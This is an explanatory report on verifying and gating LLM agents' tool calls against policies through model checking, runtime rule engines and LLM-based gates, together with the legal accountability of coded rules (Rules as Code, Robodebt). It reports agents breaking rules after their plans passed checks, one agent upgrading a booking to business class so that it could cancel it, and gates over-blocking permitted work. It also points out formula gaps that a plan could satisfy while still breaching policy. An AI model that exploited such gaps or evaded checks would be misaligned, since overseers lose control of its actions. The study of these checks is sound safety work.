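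| With verification | 80% | 56% |
| With sub-plans as well | 80% | 58% |
| With a monitor during execution as well | 100% | 100% |

An agent can still violate rules after its plan is verified, because it is free to depart from the plan. With sub-plans, almost all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, but the agent still committed 12 violations without the monitor. The monitor blocks any call that would violate a formula, and the same formulas define what counts as a violation. For rules about order and preconditions, compliance below 100% with the monitor on would therefore indicate a bug.

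The success rates are less certain because the main results come from one attempt at each task. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer chances to repair the plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% (95% interval 46.3 to 55.3) and AgentSpec, one of the two monitors, 48.0% (45.5 to 50.5).

### What the plans conform to

All of these figures are relative to 98 formulas, which a language model drafted from the policies and tool descriptions. He and colleagues then spent a few hours per benchmark checking the drafts against the policies clause by clause and writing missing rules by hand. They found more wrong encodings and missing rules later, while auditing the results, but do not report how many.

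At least one mismatch remains in the published list. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount:

amount = 100 × passengers ∨ amount = 50 × passengers

A separate formula requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed but doesn't link either case to an amount. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still pass the check, unless the software is stricter than the printed formulas.

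The cancellation rule has a similar gap. The full policy also allows cancelling business-class reservations, and in one test without guardrails, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it qualify. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their formula only requires an earlier lookup that shows business class. An agent could satisfy the formula by upgrading the reservation, looking it up again, confirming that the passenger had not flown, and then cancelling.

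### Model checking with temporal logic

Ramani and colleagues use a language model to turn each plan from ordinary language into a Kripke structure, in which each state is labelled with the facts that are true in it. The language model also writes the goal in linear temporal logic, usually as "eventually, these facts are true". The model checker NuSMV then determines whether the plan reaches the goal. The check doesn't cover whether the plan is permitted, but a norm could be added as another formula.

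On a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems, GPT-5's translations led to the right verdict 95.89% of the time, with an F1 score of 96.3%. These figures exclude the 6.87% of cases where the model checker, NuSMV, returned no verdict, mostly because of syntax errors. Counting those as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89%. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.59% of the time and took a third as long. Some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote passed the check without fully reflecting the plan, so a correct verdict does not mean the translation was correct.

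CaMeLoT avoids this problem by extracting the states from the agent's Python code. It adds a plan check to CaMeL, an existing defence against malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. One of its examples comes from a team that responds to cyberattacks, where an agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it creates:

AG (createTicket → AF (resolve ∨ escalate))

The formula is in computation tree logic, a temporal logic that can distinguish between a plan's possible futures. AG means "always, on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". Suppose a plan resolves the ticket if the alert is false and otherwise just isolates the infected computer. The model checker returns the second branch as a counterexample. CaMeLoT then describes it in English, and the language model repairs the plan.

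Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for this setting and a plan that violated each one. The check caught all seven violations. Because the cases were made by hand, they show that the formulas can catch such errors, but not how often real agents make them.

Another of the seven rules requires human approval before drastic steps such as isolating a computer, but its formula only requires an earlier call to the tool that requests approval. The paper's example of a safe plan requests approval and isolates the computer on the next line, without checking whether it was granted. This plan passes the check, and unless the tool itself stops the plan after a refusal, the computer is isolated anyway. Soteria's rule about flown flights is stricter because it requires a positive result as well as a call.

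CaMeLoT would have trouble with the stricter version. It ignores the conditions in "if" statements and treats both branches as possible, so it cannot verify that a plan isolates the computer only after a "yes". It also assumes that a loop can always either run another round or end. This keeps potential violations in the analysis but can block safe plans. Soteria rejects plans with loops.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. The language model fills in one of ten templates, such as "b only after a", and ordinary code produces the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required actions on 85 of 97 tasks. Templates matter most for weaker models. When models wrote the formulas directly, 419 of GPT-4.1 nano's 655 formulas contained names that did not exist, compared with one of Haiku's 494.

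### Why long plans are difficult

A plan that makes 30 tool calls in a row, with no decisions, needs only 31 states. The number grows quickly when later steps depend on earlier results, because the checker must track every combination of those results. Ten yes-or-no results allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 30 allow more than a billion.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey, reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. It found no study that model-checked realistic long tasks such as software repair, which can take hundreds of actions. Its main search ended in May 2026, and it rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain. The upper figure of 30 is therefore better read as the longest plan researchers had tried than as a fixed limit.

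Checkers can handle longer plans if they track less information. The survey describes AgentProof, which checks workflows of up to 5,000 steps in under a second. It tracks the order of steps instead of every combination of results, so its work grows in proportion to the size of the workflow. This method could detect a plan that never checks for flown flights, but might miss one that checks for them and then ignores the result.

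Soteria instead divides the plan into sub-plans, verifies each one once, and then treats it as a single tool call. For GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, this reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8 and raised the share of plans that passed verification from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

In long tasks, an agent often can't write the whole plan in advance, because it doesn't know what the customer will say or what a search will find. Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. This is the main reason an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents, versus 3.1 cents without a guardrail.

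### Predicting the checker's verdict

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid the need to write a formal version of every new rule. A language model reads a plan and a rule in English, decides whether the plan complies, and explains why. A small neural network then uses the plan and the explanation to predict whether a model checker would agree. If it predicts disagreement, RepV reverses the language model's verdict.

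In one example, a plan for driving across an intersection had to follow the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The language model classified the plan as violating the rule. RepV estimated a 97.1% probability that this classification was wrong, and a model checker later confirmed that the plan complied.

The network learned from 400 driving plans that a model checker had labelled. RepV was right at least 95% of the time on driving tasks, in a simulator and with a real wheeled robot. With a legged robot and a drone, which had different rules, it was right at least 90% of the time.

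If the formal plan and rule are correct, a model checker's approval proves that every run of the plan follows the rule, and a rejection comes with a counterexample. RepV provides only a probability, which an agent cannot use to find the faulty step. The probability is also reliable only if new plans resemble the 400 additional plans that Yang and colleagues used to calibrate it. They expect that RepV would need retraining for medicine or finance, and somebody would have to write formal rules to label the new training data.

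RepV saves the work of formalizing each new rule, but it takes about 2.5 seconds to check a plan, while the model checker needs less than 0.1 seconds.

RepV can also learn mistakes in the formulas behind its labels. Yang and colleagues print the rule about yielding to pedestrians roughly as follows, where X means "in the next step":

```
Printed:   G pedestrian → X ¬move
Intended:  G (pedestrian → X ¬move)
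```

By the usual conventions, the printed version applies only if a pedestrian is present forever. A car would not violate it by driving at a pedestrian who later leaves the road. The missing brackets may be only a printing error. If they were also missing in the software, the model checker gave wrong labels and the network learned to predict them.

### Which norms a plan check can cover

A plan check works for norms about which tools the agent calls, in what order, and with what inputs. The examples in the table come from Soteria and CaMeLoT.

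| Kind of norm | Example | What the checker looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precondition | Cancel only if the passenger has not flown | An earlier check with the right result |
| Order | Confirm which computer is affected before isolating it | One call before another |
| Required later step | Resolve or escalate every ticket | A later call on every path |
| Limit on an input | Use at most one travel certificate per booking | The values in the call |
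| Source of an input | Take the refund amount from the reservation | Where the value came from |

Some facts, such as who can read a shared file when the agent acts, are unavailable beforehand. CaMeLoT could therefore fully reproduce only 22 of 28 security policies that CaMeL enforces during execution.

These checks don't cover tone, because a plan may contain a step such as "reply to the customer" without the words of the reply. They mostly don't cover honesty either. For example, one of Soteria's retail rules allows cancellation only if the reason is "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". The checker can verify that the agent enters one of these phrases, but the plan still passes if the agent enters "ordered by mistake" when the customer is cancelling because another shop is cheaper.

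A checker also cannot catch wrong facts returned by the tools. Soteria's proofs rely on each tool behaving as its formal description states. If the airline's records are a day old, the tool may report that a passenger has not flown even though the first flight left that morning, and a verified plan will wrongly cancel the reservation.

The Australian complaint clause would suit a plan check well. Every call that closes a complaint would need an earlier call that found either the consumer's consent or compliance with clause (c), (d) or (e). But if the agent itself records consent after a consumer types "fine, whatever" in a chat, the checker cannot determine whether the consumer agreed to close the complaint or just gave up on the conversation.

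## Checking each action while an agent runs

Some facts, such as whether the customer has agreed to a charge, are available only when an agent acts. To use them, developers put a gate between the agent and its tools. People or a language model translate the policy into formal rules beforehand, and the rules stay fixed while the agent runs.

When the agent proposes a tool call, the gate holds it back and collects the facts that the rules mention. A policy engine or a solver then evaluates the rules. The call reaches the tool only if the rules allow it. Otherwise, the agent gets a message that may name the broken rule. Most such gates also refuse the call when a record is missing or the check itself fails. This is cautious, but it means a database fault can stop the agent's work altogether.

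### What the rules can refer to

A gate that uses Cedar checks one request at a time, so other software has to supply facts about earlier events, such as "the agent has identified this customer".

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a gate called Agent-C whose rules refer directly to the trace, the recorded sequence of tool calls and results. One of their customer-service policies requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and zip code, before any other task. Their rule for looking up an order comes to this in simplified form:

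```
before get_order_details(order):
  an earlier find_user_by_email(email) that found a user
  and that user owns the order
  and the order exists
```

While the language model is still writing a call, an SMT solver checks whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back and change a single argument, but with closed models it must request the whole call again.

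The printed rule omits one of the two alternatives that the original text joins with "or". Unless another rule covers the case, a customer who correctly gives a name and zip code can't get any information about the order. At a gate, this kind of translation error causes over-blocking, the refusal of actions that the original text allows.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype that attaches duties to permissions. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. The gate allows the installation, adds the duty to the tool's result and sets a deadline. It can't make the agent send the notice, but it raises an alert if the deadline passes without one. Cedar has no equivalent to these duties. AgenticRei can also waive duties,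 rank rules, and reason about categories, so a ban on reading protected health information covers a child's cancer record without listing it.

Joshi and colleagues go too far when they say that engines like Cedar can't express another of their examples, a rule that bans exports of regulated data except by an agent with approval from a named compliance authority. Cedar can produce the same decisions if the exception is written in an `unless` clause, but it can't keep the exception as a separate rule that the compliance department could own and amend.

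Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, write the rules in Lean and divide them into permits, requirements and forbids. A call goes through only if

some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no forbid applies ∧ no rule returns an error

The rules can refer to the previous relevant event, to any earlier event, or to a condition that has held since some event. A rule can therefore require the agent to look up an order before changing it, or allow only one change. The researchers proved that the gate's program allows a call exactly when the call satisfies the rules as temporal logic defines them.

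The proof doesn't cover the translation. A language model drafted the 45 customer service rules, and people corrected them. Two of the rules are stricter than the policy, and the gate stopped 164 calls only because of those two rules. The proof also doesn't cover detecting whether a customer has agreed to something. In the experiments, a language model did this from the conversation and sometimes got it wrong.

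### Translating a medical policy into Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) automates the translation into Cedar. Its pipeline starts from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the written policy. An ordinary program turns the tool descriptions into a schema, the fixed vocabulary for the rules, and Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules. Cedar's software then checks for syntax errors, names outside the schema, rules that have no effect and rules that conflict. Gemini 3 Pro gets up to three more attempts to fix any problems. A smaller Gemini model then judges whether the rules match the text.

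They tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, which has 300 tasks for an agent that reads and updates patient records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they borrowed one from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). Hong's group had generated 88 rules with language models and hand-coded 23 of them. Of the other 65, the group judged 31 to be out of scope, for example because the sentence only gave information, and 23 to be impossible to code, such as rules about tone. One more was already part of the benchmark's software, and ten needed medical knowledge that the group didn't have.

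Mondl and colleagues report that their pipeline covers more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules, but they don't give a number. The rule set they publish contains 39 prohibitions, but only 19 cite the policy. The other 20 come from the program code of Hong's server, which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed separately. One Cedar rule may cover several of the policy's rules or only part of one, so these counts don't show which version covers more.

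A separate program reads the trace and gives Cedar facts about it. To decide whether a doctor asked for urgency, the program searches the doctor's messages for words such as "stat", "asap" and "right away". A message like "this can't wait until Monday" may not match, and Cedar would then refuse an urgent order that the policy allows.

The researchers replayed recorded traces from the three setups that Hong's group had compared, rather than running an agent behind the gate. They counted a trace as blocked if any call in it broke a Cedar rule. The last column of the table comes from subtracting their figures.

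| Setup | All traces blocked | Blocked among traces that tried to write | Blocked among traces that only read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 (100%) | 2 of 211 |
| A separate tool for each kind of record | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 (94%) | 94 of 216 |
| The same tools with Hong's hand-coded checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 (99%) | 82 of 214 |

Some of the rules apply to reading as well as writing, so they can block a trace that never attempts to write. Mondl and colleagues state that this cannot happen, but their own totals contradict them. One such rule forbids any further tool call after a tool error, so it also stops an agent that corrects a typing mistake and tries again.

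### Why a block rate is not enough

The high block rates can't show whether the blocks were right, because a gate that refused every write would score 100%. The paper treats these rates as a sign of broad coverage.

Two rules, which each fired 416 times, account for many of the blocked writes. They require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it changes a record. The recorded agents weren't working behind this gate, so many had probably skipped that exchange, and in those cases the block was correct. But Hong's hand-coded checks include their own confirmation step, so some of the 85 traces blocked in that setup may contain a confirmation that the program failed to recognize.

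A replay also can't show how a block would have affected the rest of the task. After the refusal, the agent could have asked the user to confirm and then repeated the call, adding only one question, or it might have failed the whole task.

At least one rule is too strict. Hong's server accepted only "stat", meaning immediate, as the priority of an order, and the transcription turned this into a general ban on every other value. Another rule, taken from the policy, forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. In simplified form:

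```
forbid order when priority ≠ "stat"
forbid order when priority = "stat" and no request for urgency
```

If a doctor wants a routine referral, the first rule blocks it when the agent marks it "routine" and the second blocks it when the agent marks it "stat". The policy forbids only urgency that nobody requested. The first rule fired 280 times.

To measure over-blocking, someone who knows the policy would have to label each proposed call as allowed or forbidden, given the trace up to that point and without seeing the gate's verdict. Two rates would then describe the gate:

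over-blocking rate = allowed calls refused / all allowed calls

miss rate = forbidden calls let through / all forbidden calls

In the bottom row of the table, 85 of the 86 traces were blocked, a rate of 99%. This rate doesn't measure how many of the blocks were correct. If 80 of the traces broke the policy, at least five blocks were wrong, and if only 20 did, at least 65 were wrong.

Labelling whole tasks would take less work but would be too coarse. Even if a customer is entitled to a booking, the gate should refuse the booking call if the agent makes it before the customer has agreed to the price.

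### Generating compliance tests

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. GPT-5.4 reads a section of a manual and invents a scenario, such as an employee asking for a monitor that is in stock. It then writes checks on the agent's trace, for instance that the agent looks at the inventory before sending someone to fetch the monitor and does not order a new one.

Separately, the model writes a description of what must be true before each tool call and what changes after it. An SMT solver searches for traces of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the description disagree. If a trace passes the checks but violates the description, the checks may be too weak. If the description allows a trace that fails only one check, that check may be too strict. A language model decides what to repair, and the process runs for at most five rounds.

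The model generated 703 tests in six domains, including airline service and cabin safety, and 297 passed validation. The researchers read them all and removed 12, leaving 285. Since GPT-5.4 wrote both versions, both could contain the same misreading of the manual, but the researchers found no such case. The tests that failed validation may well come from the harder parts of the manuals, so the benchmark could be easier than the manuals.

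These tests are for agents, but they could also measure how often a gate blocks actions it should allow. A developer would run the gate on traces that pass every check and count the refusals.

A gate that works by refusing calls can miss steps that the agent omits. When Anand and colleagues tested six models, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a call that the agent never made. A gate can catch a missing step if a later call depends on it. But if the agent stops before the last required step, there is no call to refuse, and only something like AgenticRei's deadlines would reveal the omission.

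### Code or a model that reads the policy

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a language model as the gate instead of translating the policy. Before each call that changes data, the model takes as input the policy, a generated checklist and the whole conversation. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent a description of what is missing.

PolicyGuard was compared with ToolGuard, which translates the policy into Python code and has no access to the conversation. The comparison used the airline part of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Of its 50 tasks, 26 require the agent to change something and 24 require it to refuse. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

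| Agent | All tasks: no gate | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Tasks that require a change: no gate | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 | 50 | 19 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 | 23 | 12 | 23 |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled every refusal task correctly. ToolGuard's main problem was that it blocked too many actions. On tasks that require a change, it refused 74–79% of the attempted changes, compared with 36–55% for PolicyGuard. Some of these refusals were right, because the agent had acted too early.

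With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the advantage was much smaller on the retail and telecom tasks, where PolicyGuard raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

The airline results also reflect access to the conversation more than translation. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard that had no checklist, GPT-5.4 failed all 104 attempts at tasks that require a change. With the conversation, it had succeeded in 26% of them. A language model without the conversation therefore did even worse than ToolGuard's code. Translated rules that receive confirmations as facts, like LeanGuard's, should avoid much of ToolGuard's over-blocking.

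The share of a policy that code can enforce depends on what information the code can use. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup, so a check of the call alone cannot enforce them. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements in tau2-bench, but they counted requirements differently and allowed the code to look up records and ask the user to confirm through a fixed prompt.

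A model that reads the policy also makes mistakes. Gemini refused a change after the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because the reply wasn't just the word "yes". The generated checklist gave some passengers three free bags instead of the four in the policy. PolicyGuard may catch such an error because its prompt includes the original policy, but a gate that has only the translated rule cannot. Fixed code is more consistent, though, and much faster. PolicyGuard added between 13 and 45 seconds to the average task, while AgenticRei reaches a verdict in under 10 milliseconds.

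It therefore makes sense to check amounts, ownership and the order of steps with code, and to use a model for questions such as whether the customer agreed. The model's answer can then go into the formal rule as a fact, where a person can check it later.

### Do formal gates make agents useless?

Good evidence supports this worry. ToolGuard lowered Claude's success rate by 14 points. Sankar's group also tested LeanGuard on a second benchmark, DTap, with agents that were allowed to read data but not change it. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53% to 12.5%, although it stayed at 75% in telecom, where those tasks rarely require changing data. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn the protection off if its rules are too strict.

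Hong and colleagues found no such loss. With GPT-5 as the agent, their hand-coded checks raised task success from 59% to 72% for an in-car voice assistant and from 59% to 67% on the medical records. The rise on the airline tasks, from 68% to 70%, could be chance. They suggest that a refusal with a reason lets the agent correct itself instead of finishing with a wrong result. This is good evidence that a small set of rules that people have written and tested need not lower task success, but it doesn't cover a larger generated set like the Cedar rules, which nobody has tested for task success.

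Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the policy. By this measure, Agent-C also appears to help, raising GPT-5's success rate from 66% to 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 72% to 75%. However, the agents without a gate lost points for every violation, which may explain the gains.

LeanGuard's results on tau2-bench avoid this problem because they measure task completion separately from compliance. Five Qwen models completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate, 68.9% when the gate only refused, and 70.9% when it also explained which rule the call had broken. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be due to chance. If it is real, the explaining gate prevented about 25 successes in 1,390 runs. In at least 28 runs without a gate, agents made changes that the rules forbid. Losing those successes would be worthwhile to prevent refunds to the wrong account,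 but not to prevent skipped lookups.

Explaining a refusal sometimes helps an agent recover. Agents met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of refused actions when given an explanation, compared with 5.5% when given only a refusal. Many of the other refused actions should not be carried out at all. After a refusal, an agent may also be able to switch to another verified plan.

For 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, Lean found a corrected call and proved that the rules allow it. The correction was usually to send a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search only after the tasks had ended, so its effect on task success is unknown. The proof can't show that the customer wants the corrected call, so the agent should ask before making it.

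A company can estimate over-blocking before it relies on a gate. To count violations by agents without guardrails, Hong and colleagues ran their checks in a mode that recorded each refusal but let the call go ahead. A company could do the same in a test copy of its system, then have staff who know the policy label the calls the gate would have refused and a sample of those it would have allowed.

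## Who answers for the formal version

A company can decide which of its gate's refusals are correct because it wrote the policy the gate enforces, but it has no such authority over a statute. Translating a statute requires interpreting it, and experienced coders have written quite different rules for the same provisions. A supplier or a programmer may interpret a law, but only some bodies, mainly courts, can settle its meaning for everyone else. Even a formal rule that passed every test is wrong if a court interprets the statute differently.

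However, most rules never reach a court, and the harm a wrong one does before it is corrected depends largely on the code's legal status.

### The legal status of code

*Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020) discusses Rules as Code, a proposal for governments to publish an official version of some rules that computers can run, alongside the ordinary text. This OECD working paper, which does not represent the organisation's official views, leaves the legal status of the code version open. COHUBICOL finds no consensus even on what Rules as Code is. There are three main options for the code's legal status: the text prevails and the code is only an aid, the text prevails but agencies apply the code in practice, or the legislature enacts both together.

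Code that serves as an aid can save a lot of duplicated work. Businesses and agencies already code the same laws separately, mostly out of public view, and a single official version would be more consistent and easier to inspect. Writing this code can also expose mistakes in existing software. *Closing the Loop* reports that work with Catala uncovered a bug in the program that the French family benefits agency used to calculate payments.

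The difficulty is that people will rely on the aid. Suppose a regulator publishes code for the complaint clause but leaves out the ban. A supplier builds its software on it and closes every complaint on arrival. A court would apply the written clause and find the supplier in breach, even though the supplier had followed the official code. Mohun and Roberts ask whether the government would be liable for such a mistake, but do not answer.

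When an agency applies the code to every case, decisions are fast and people in the same situation get the same result. The legal text still prevails over the code, but only for people who challenge a decision, and everyone else gets the program's result. The legal scholar McIntyre, whom Mohun and Roberts quote, objects that coding the law replaces the evolving values of judges with the values of programmers and favours value choices made in the past. Mohun and Roberts reply that agencies and businesses already run coded interpretations of the law, so official public code would improve an existing practice. This is a good argument for publishing the code, but it only partly answers McIntyre, because a published program still applies one reading of the law until somebody changes it, and a judge reviews that reading only if somebody sues.

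Enacting text and code together would let coders ask drafters what a phrase means while the drafters can still change it. Mohun and Roberts report early signs that writing the code makes legal drafting more rigorous. Agencies could also apply the rule as soon as it takes effect. But if both versions have equal authority, a court has to decide what to do when they differ. Canadian courts face a similar problem with federal statutes, whose English and French versions are equally authoritative, and they look for a meaning that the two share. This is harder with code, which gives exactly one result for each set of facts. Most legislators also could not read the code they were voting on.

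A legislature could get most of the benefit by drafting the two versions together and enacting only the natural-language text. Parties to a contract have more freedom, since they can agree that the code prevails, but they should know what it does before they sign.

Mohun and Roberts also suggest that coded rules might make some appeals unnecessary by reducing ambiguity. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a reason to doubt this, because its central rule was unambiguous but still unlawful.

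### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme used fixed business rules rather than a language model. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI, but data scientists at the national science agency warned that the data might not be good enough. The later official inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called the system "extremely rigid".

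Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains what made it unlawful. A person's benefit depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme used an average:

```
Law:     income(f) = what the person earned in fortnight f
Scheme:  income(f) = total for the period / number of fortnights
```

Suppose, using invented rates, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights with no income. The correct payment is $600 each time. The scheme averages the year's income to $1,000 a fortnight, which reduces the calculated payment to $200, so the person appears to owe 13 × $400 = $5,200.

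The two versions give the same result for anyone with a steady income, but testing a single case of someone who worked only half the year would have exposed the error. Carney notes that the departments already had data showing that many recipients' incomes varied. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, so people had to disprove debts for which the government had no adequate evidence.

Staff had previously raised about 20,000 debts a year, whereas Robodebt raised 20,000 a week. In total, it raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion, a total that Carney says has since risen to A$2.4 billion after a further settlement.

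Several institutions could have stopped the scheme earlier. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against it in around 210 cases, but the hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have moved a case to a public hearing, but the government never appealed. The inquiry found that the government was avoiding a ruling that would apply to the whole scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had strong powers but did not use them fully, and left doubts about the scheme's legality out of the published reports. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016. The government still raised debts solely from averages until November 2019, when the Federal Court ruled against it.

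The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). Its *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, the commission called for a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of the process, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit such systems.

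Many of the other recommendations concern legal advice. Proposals for new policies should state whether they need a change in the law, and ministers should receive any advice on that question with the proposal. These measures matter for coded rules because a programmer can correctly implement an instruction that is unlawful.

### Code that outlives the law

A formal rule can also become wrong without anyone changing it. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers have to complete certain activities to keep their benefits. A 2022 amendment gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel a payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the mostly automated system went more than two years without a matching update. In effect, the law had changed from "must cancel" to "may cancel", but the system still applied "must cancel".

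According to Austaxpolicy, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. Information Age reports that about 1,000 people were affected. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* describes the department's response, including a legal review and a separate review of the IT system against policy and business rules. Both reviews are necessary because a system can follow its business rules exactly, as Robodebt's apparently did, while the rules themselves break the law.

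### When a model writes the rules

People wrote the rules in both of these cases, so keeping language models out of the process does not make it safe. But models change how much there is to check. Horner and colleagues cite a rate of four to five pages a day for human coders, so a 274-page document would take them 11 to 14 working weeks. Amazon's service produced 1,467 rules from a document of that length. If a lawyer spends five minutes on each rule, the review takes 122 hours, or about three weeks. That is much faster than coding by hand, but with hand coding at least one person has read every clause by the time the program exists. When a model writes the program, a manager who already has it running may be reluctant to wait three weeks for approval.

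A fast translator makes it easier to keep up with amendments, which might have helped with the Targeted Compliance Framework. However, a model that retranslates a whole law may also translate unamended clauses differently. A solver can compare the old and new rules, and a person should check any difference that the amendment does not explain.

When a model translates the norm, there is also no drafter who can state what the rule was meant to do. A human coder can explain why "complied with clause (c)" should mean performing the duty and not merely avoiding a violation. The explanation has no legal authority, since a court interprets the law and not the coder's intentions, but a reviewer can disagree with it. A model will also give an explanation if asked, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the rule. It is better to have the model list its choices and reasons as it translates,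 and to have a person accept or replace each reason. One advantage of using a model is that a team can keep the exact prompt and model version and repeat the translation years later, when a human coder may have left or forgotten the details.

The organisation that applies a rule should answer for it. UNSW Allens Hub (2023) helped write a submission to an inquiry, which argues that it should be clear and documented which entity made a decision and how the decision falls within that entity's legal powers. The burden of proof should lie with that entity. An agency could not meet this standard by pointing out that a model wrote the rule or that a supplier sold it the software.

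### Whether reviewers understand the rules

A signature on a formal rule means little if the signer could not tell what the rule does. The best evidence on this comes from cloud computing, where access policies determine which stored files people can open. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that describes what such a policy allows.

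The tool first builds an automaton that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows, then converts it into a text pattern that covers all the permitted file names. This pattern is accurate but can be very long. In one example, a musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics, and the pattern has over 4,000 characters. A language model shortens it to one line, which covers the `.mp3` files in one folder and the `.txt` files in another. Finally, a program measures how closely the two patterns match:

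similarity = names covered by both patterns / names covered by either pattern

If the similarity is below a threshold that the user sets, the tool shows the long pattern instead.

In the user study, 41 graduate students and software engineers reviewed policies twice, first in their raw form and then with PolicySummarizer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Raw policy | With PolicySummarizer |
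| --- | --- | --- |
| List all the storage locations a policy opens | 61 | 100 |
| Name one location it opens outside a certain folder | 71 | 85 |
| List what a revised policy newly allows | 44 | 95 |
| List what a revised policy no longer allows | 39 | 93 |

The correct answer to both questions about the revised policy was "nothing", because the revision changed the wording but not the effect. Most people who read the raw policies saw changes that did not exist.

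Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since everyone used the tool second. To estimate this effect, Vatsa and colleagues assume that people would correct half their wrong answers on a second attempt without help. On that assumption, accuracy on the hardest task would have risen from 39% to about 70% anyway. Practice could then explain more than half of the gain, but not all of it.

The study also tests only part of what a legal reviewer has to do. PolicySummarizer works out what a policy allows, and the participants mainly had to read the result, not compare the policy with a statute. Anyone could have understood from a good description of Robodebt that the system divided a person's income evenly between fortnights. But to see the problem, they also had to know that the law required the actual income for each fortnight. A reviewer therefore needs the description and the source clause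 side by side.

The description should be generated from the formal rule by a method that someone can check. Vatsa and colleagues also asked language models to predict whether a policy would allow each of 20 requests. The policy allowed half of them, so guessing would score 50%. The reasoning models scored only 59–68%, although their explanations of the policies were fluent and consistent. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but a reviewer still can't judge a description's accuracy from how well it reads. Fixed templates like Amazon's avoid the problem, but their English is clumsier.

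For important reviews, Vatsa and colleagues recommend accepting a shortened pattern only if it matches the original exactly. In their tests, this was true for 497 of 546 Amazon policies, so reviewers would have had to read the long pattern for the other 9%.

### A record for each rule

A reviewer's understanding is lost unless somebody writes it down. *Closing the Loop* proposes that every step of a calculation come with an explanation, the provision it relies on and the value it produced. This is useful for finding out how a program reached one decision. It does not explain why someone chose this version of the rule, so the rule needs a record of its own. For the complaint clause, the record could look like this:

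| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Source | Clause 8.2.1(a)(xiv) of the 2012 Code, quoted in full, with the clauses it refers to |
| Formal rule | One ban on closing complaints, four permissions, and their ranking |
| Author | The model and its version, the prompt, the date, and any later edits by people |
| Interpretive choices | "Complied with (c)" means performing the duty in (c). Under the other reading, a supplier that reached the consumer at once could close the complaint without consent. |
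| Tests | One lawful closure for each ground and one unlawful closure with no ground, with the date and results |
| Approver | The name and position of the lawyer who compared the rule with the clause, and any objections |
| Version | The dates between which the rule applies, and the events that require a new review, such as an amendment to any clause listed under "Source" |
| Appeal | Who will decide the case again from the text of the clause, and who must correct the rule if it was wrong |

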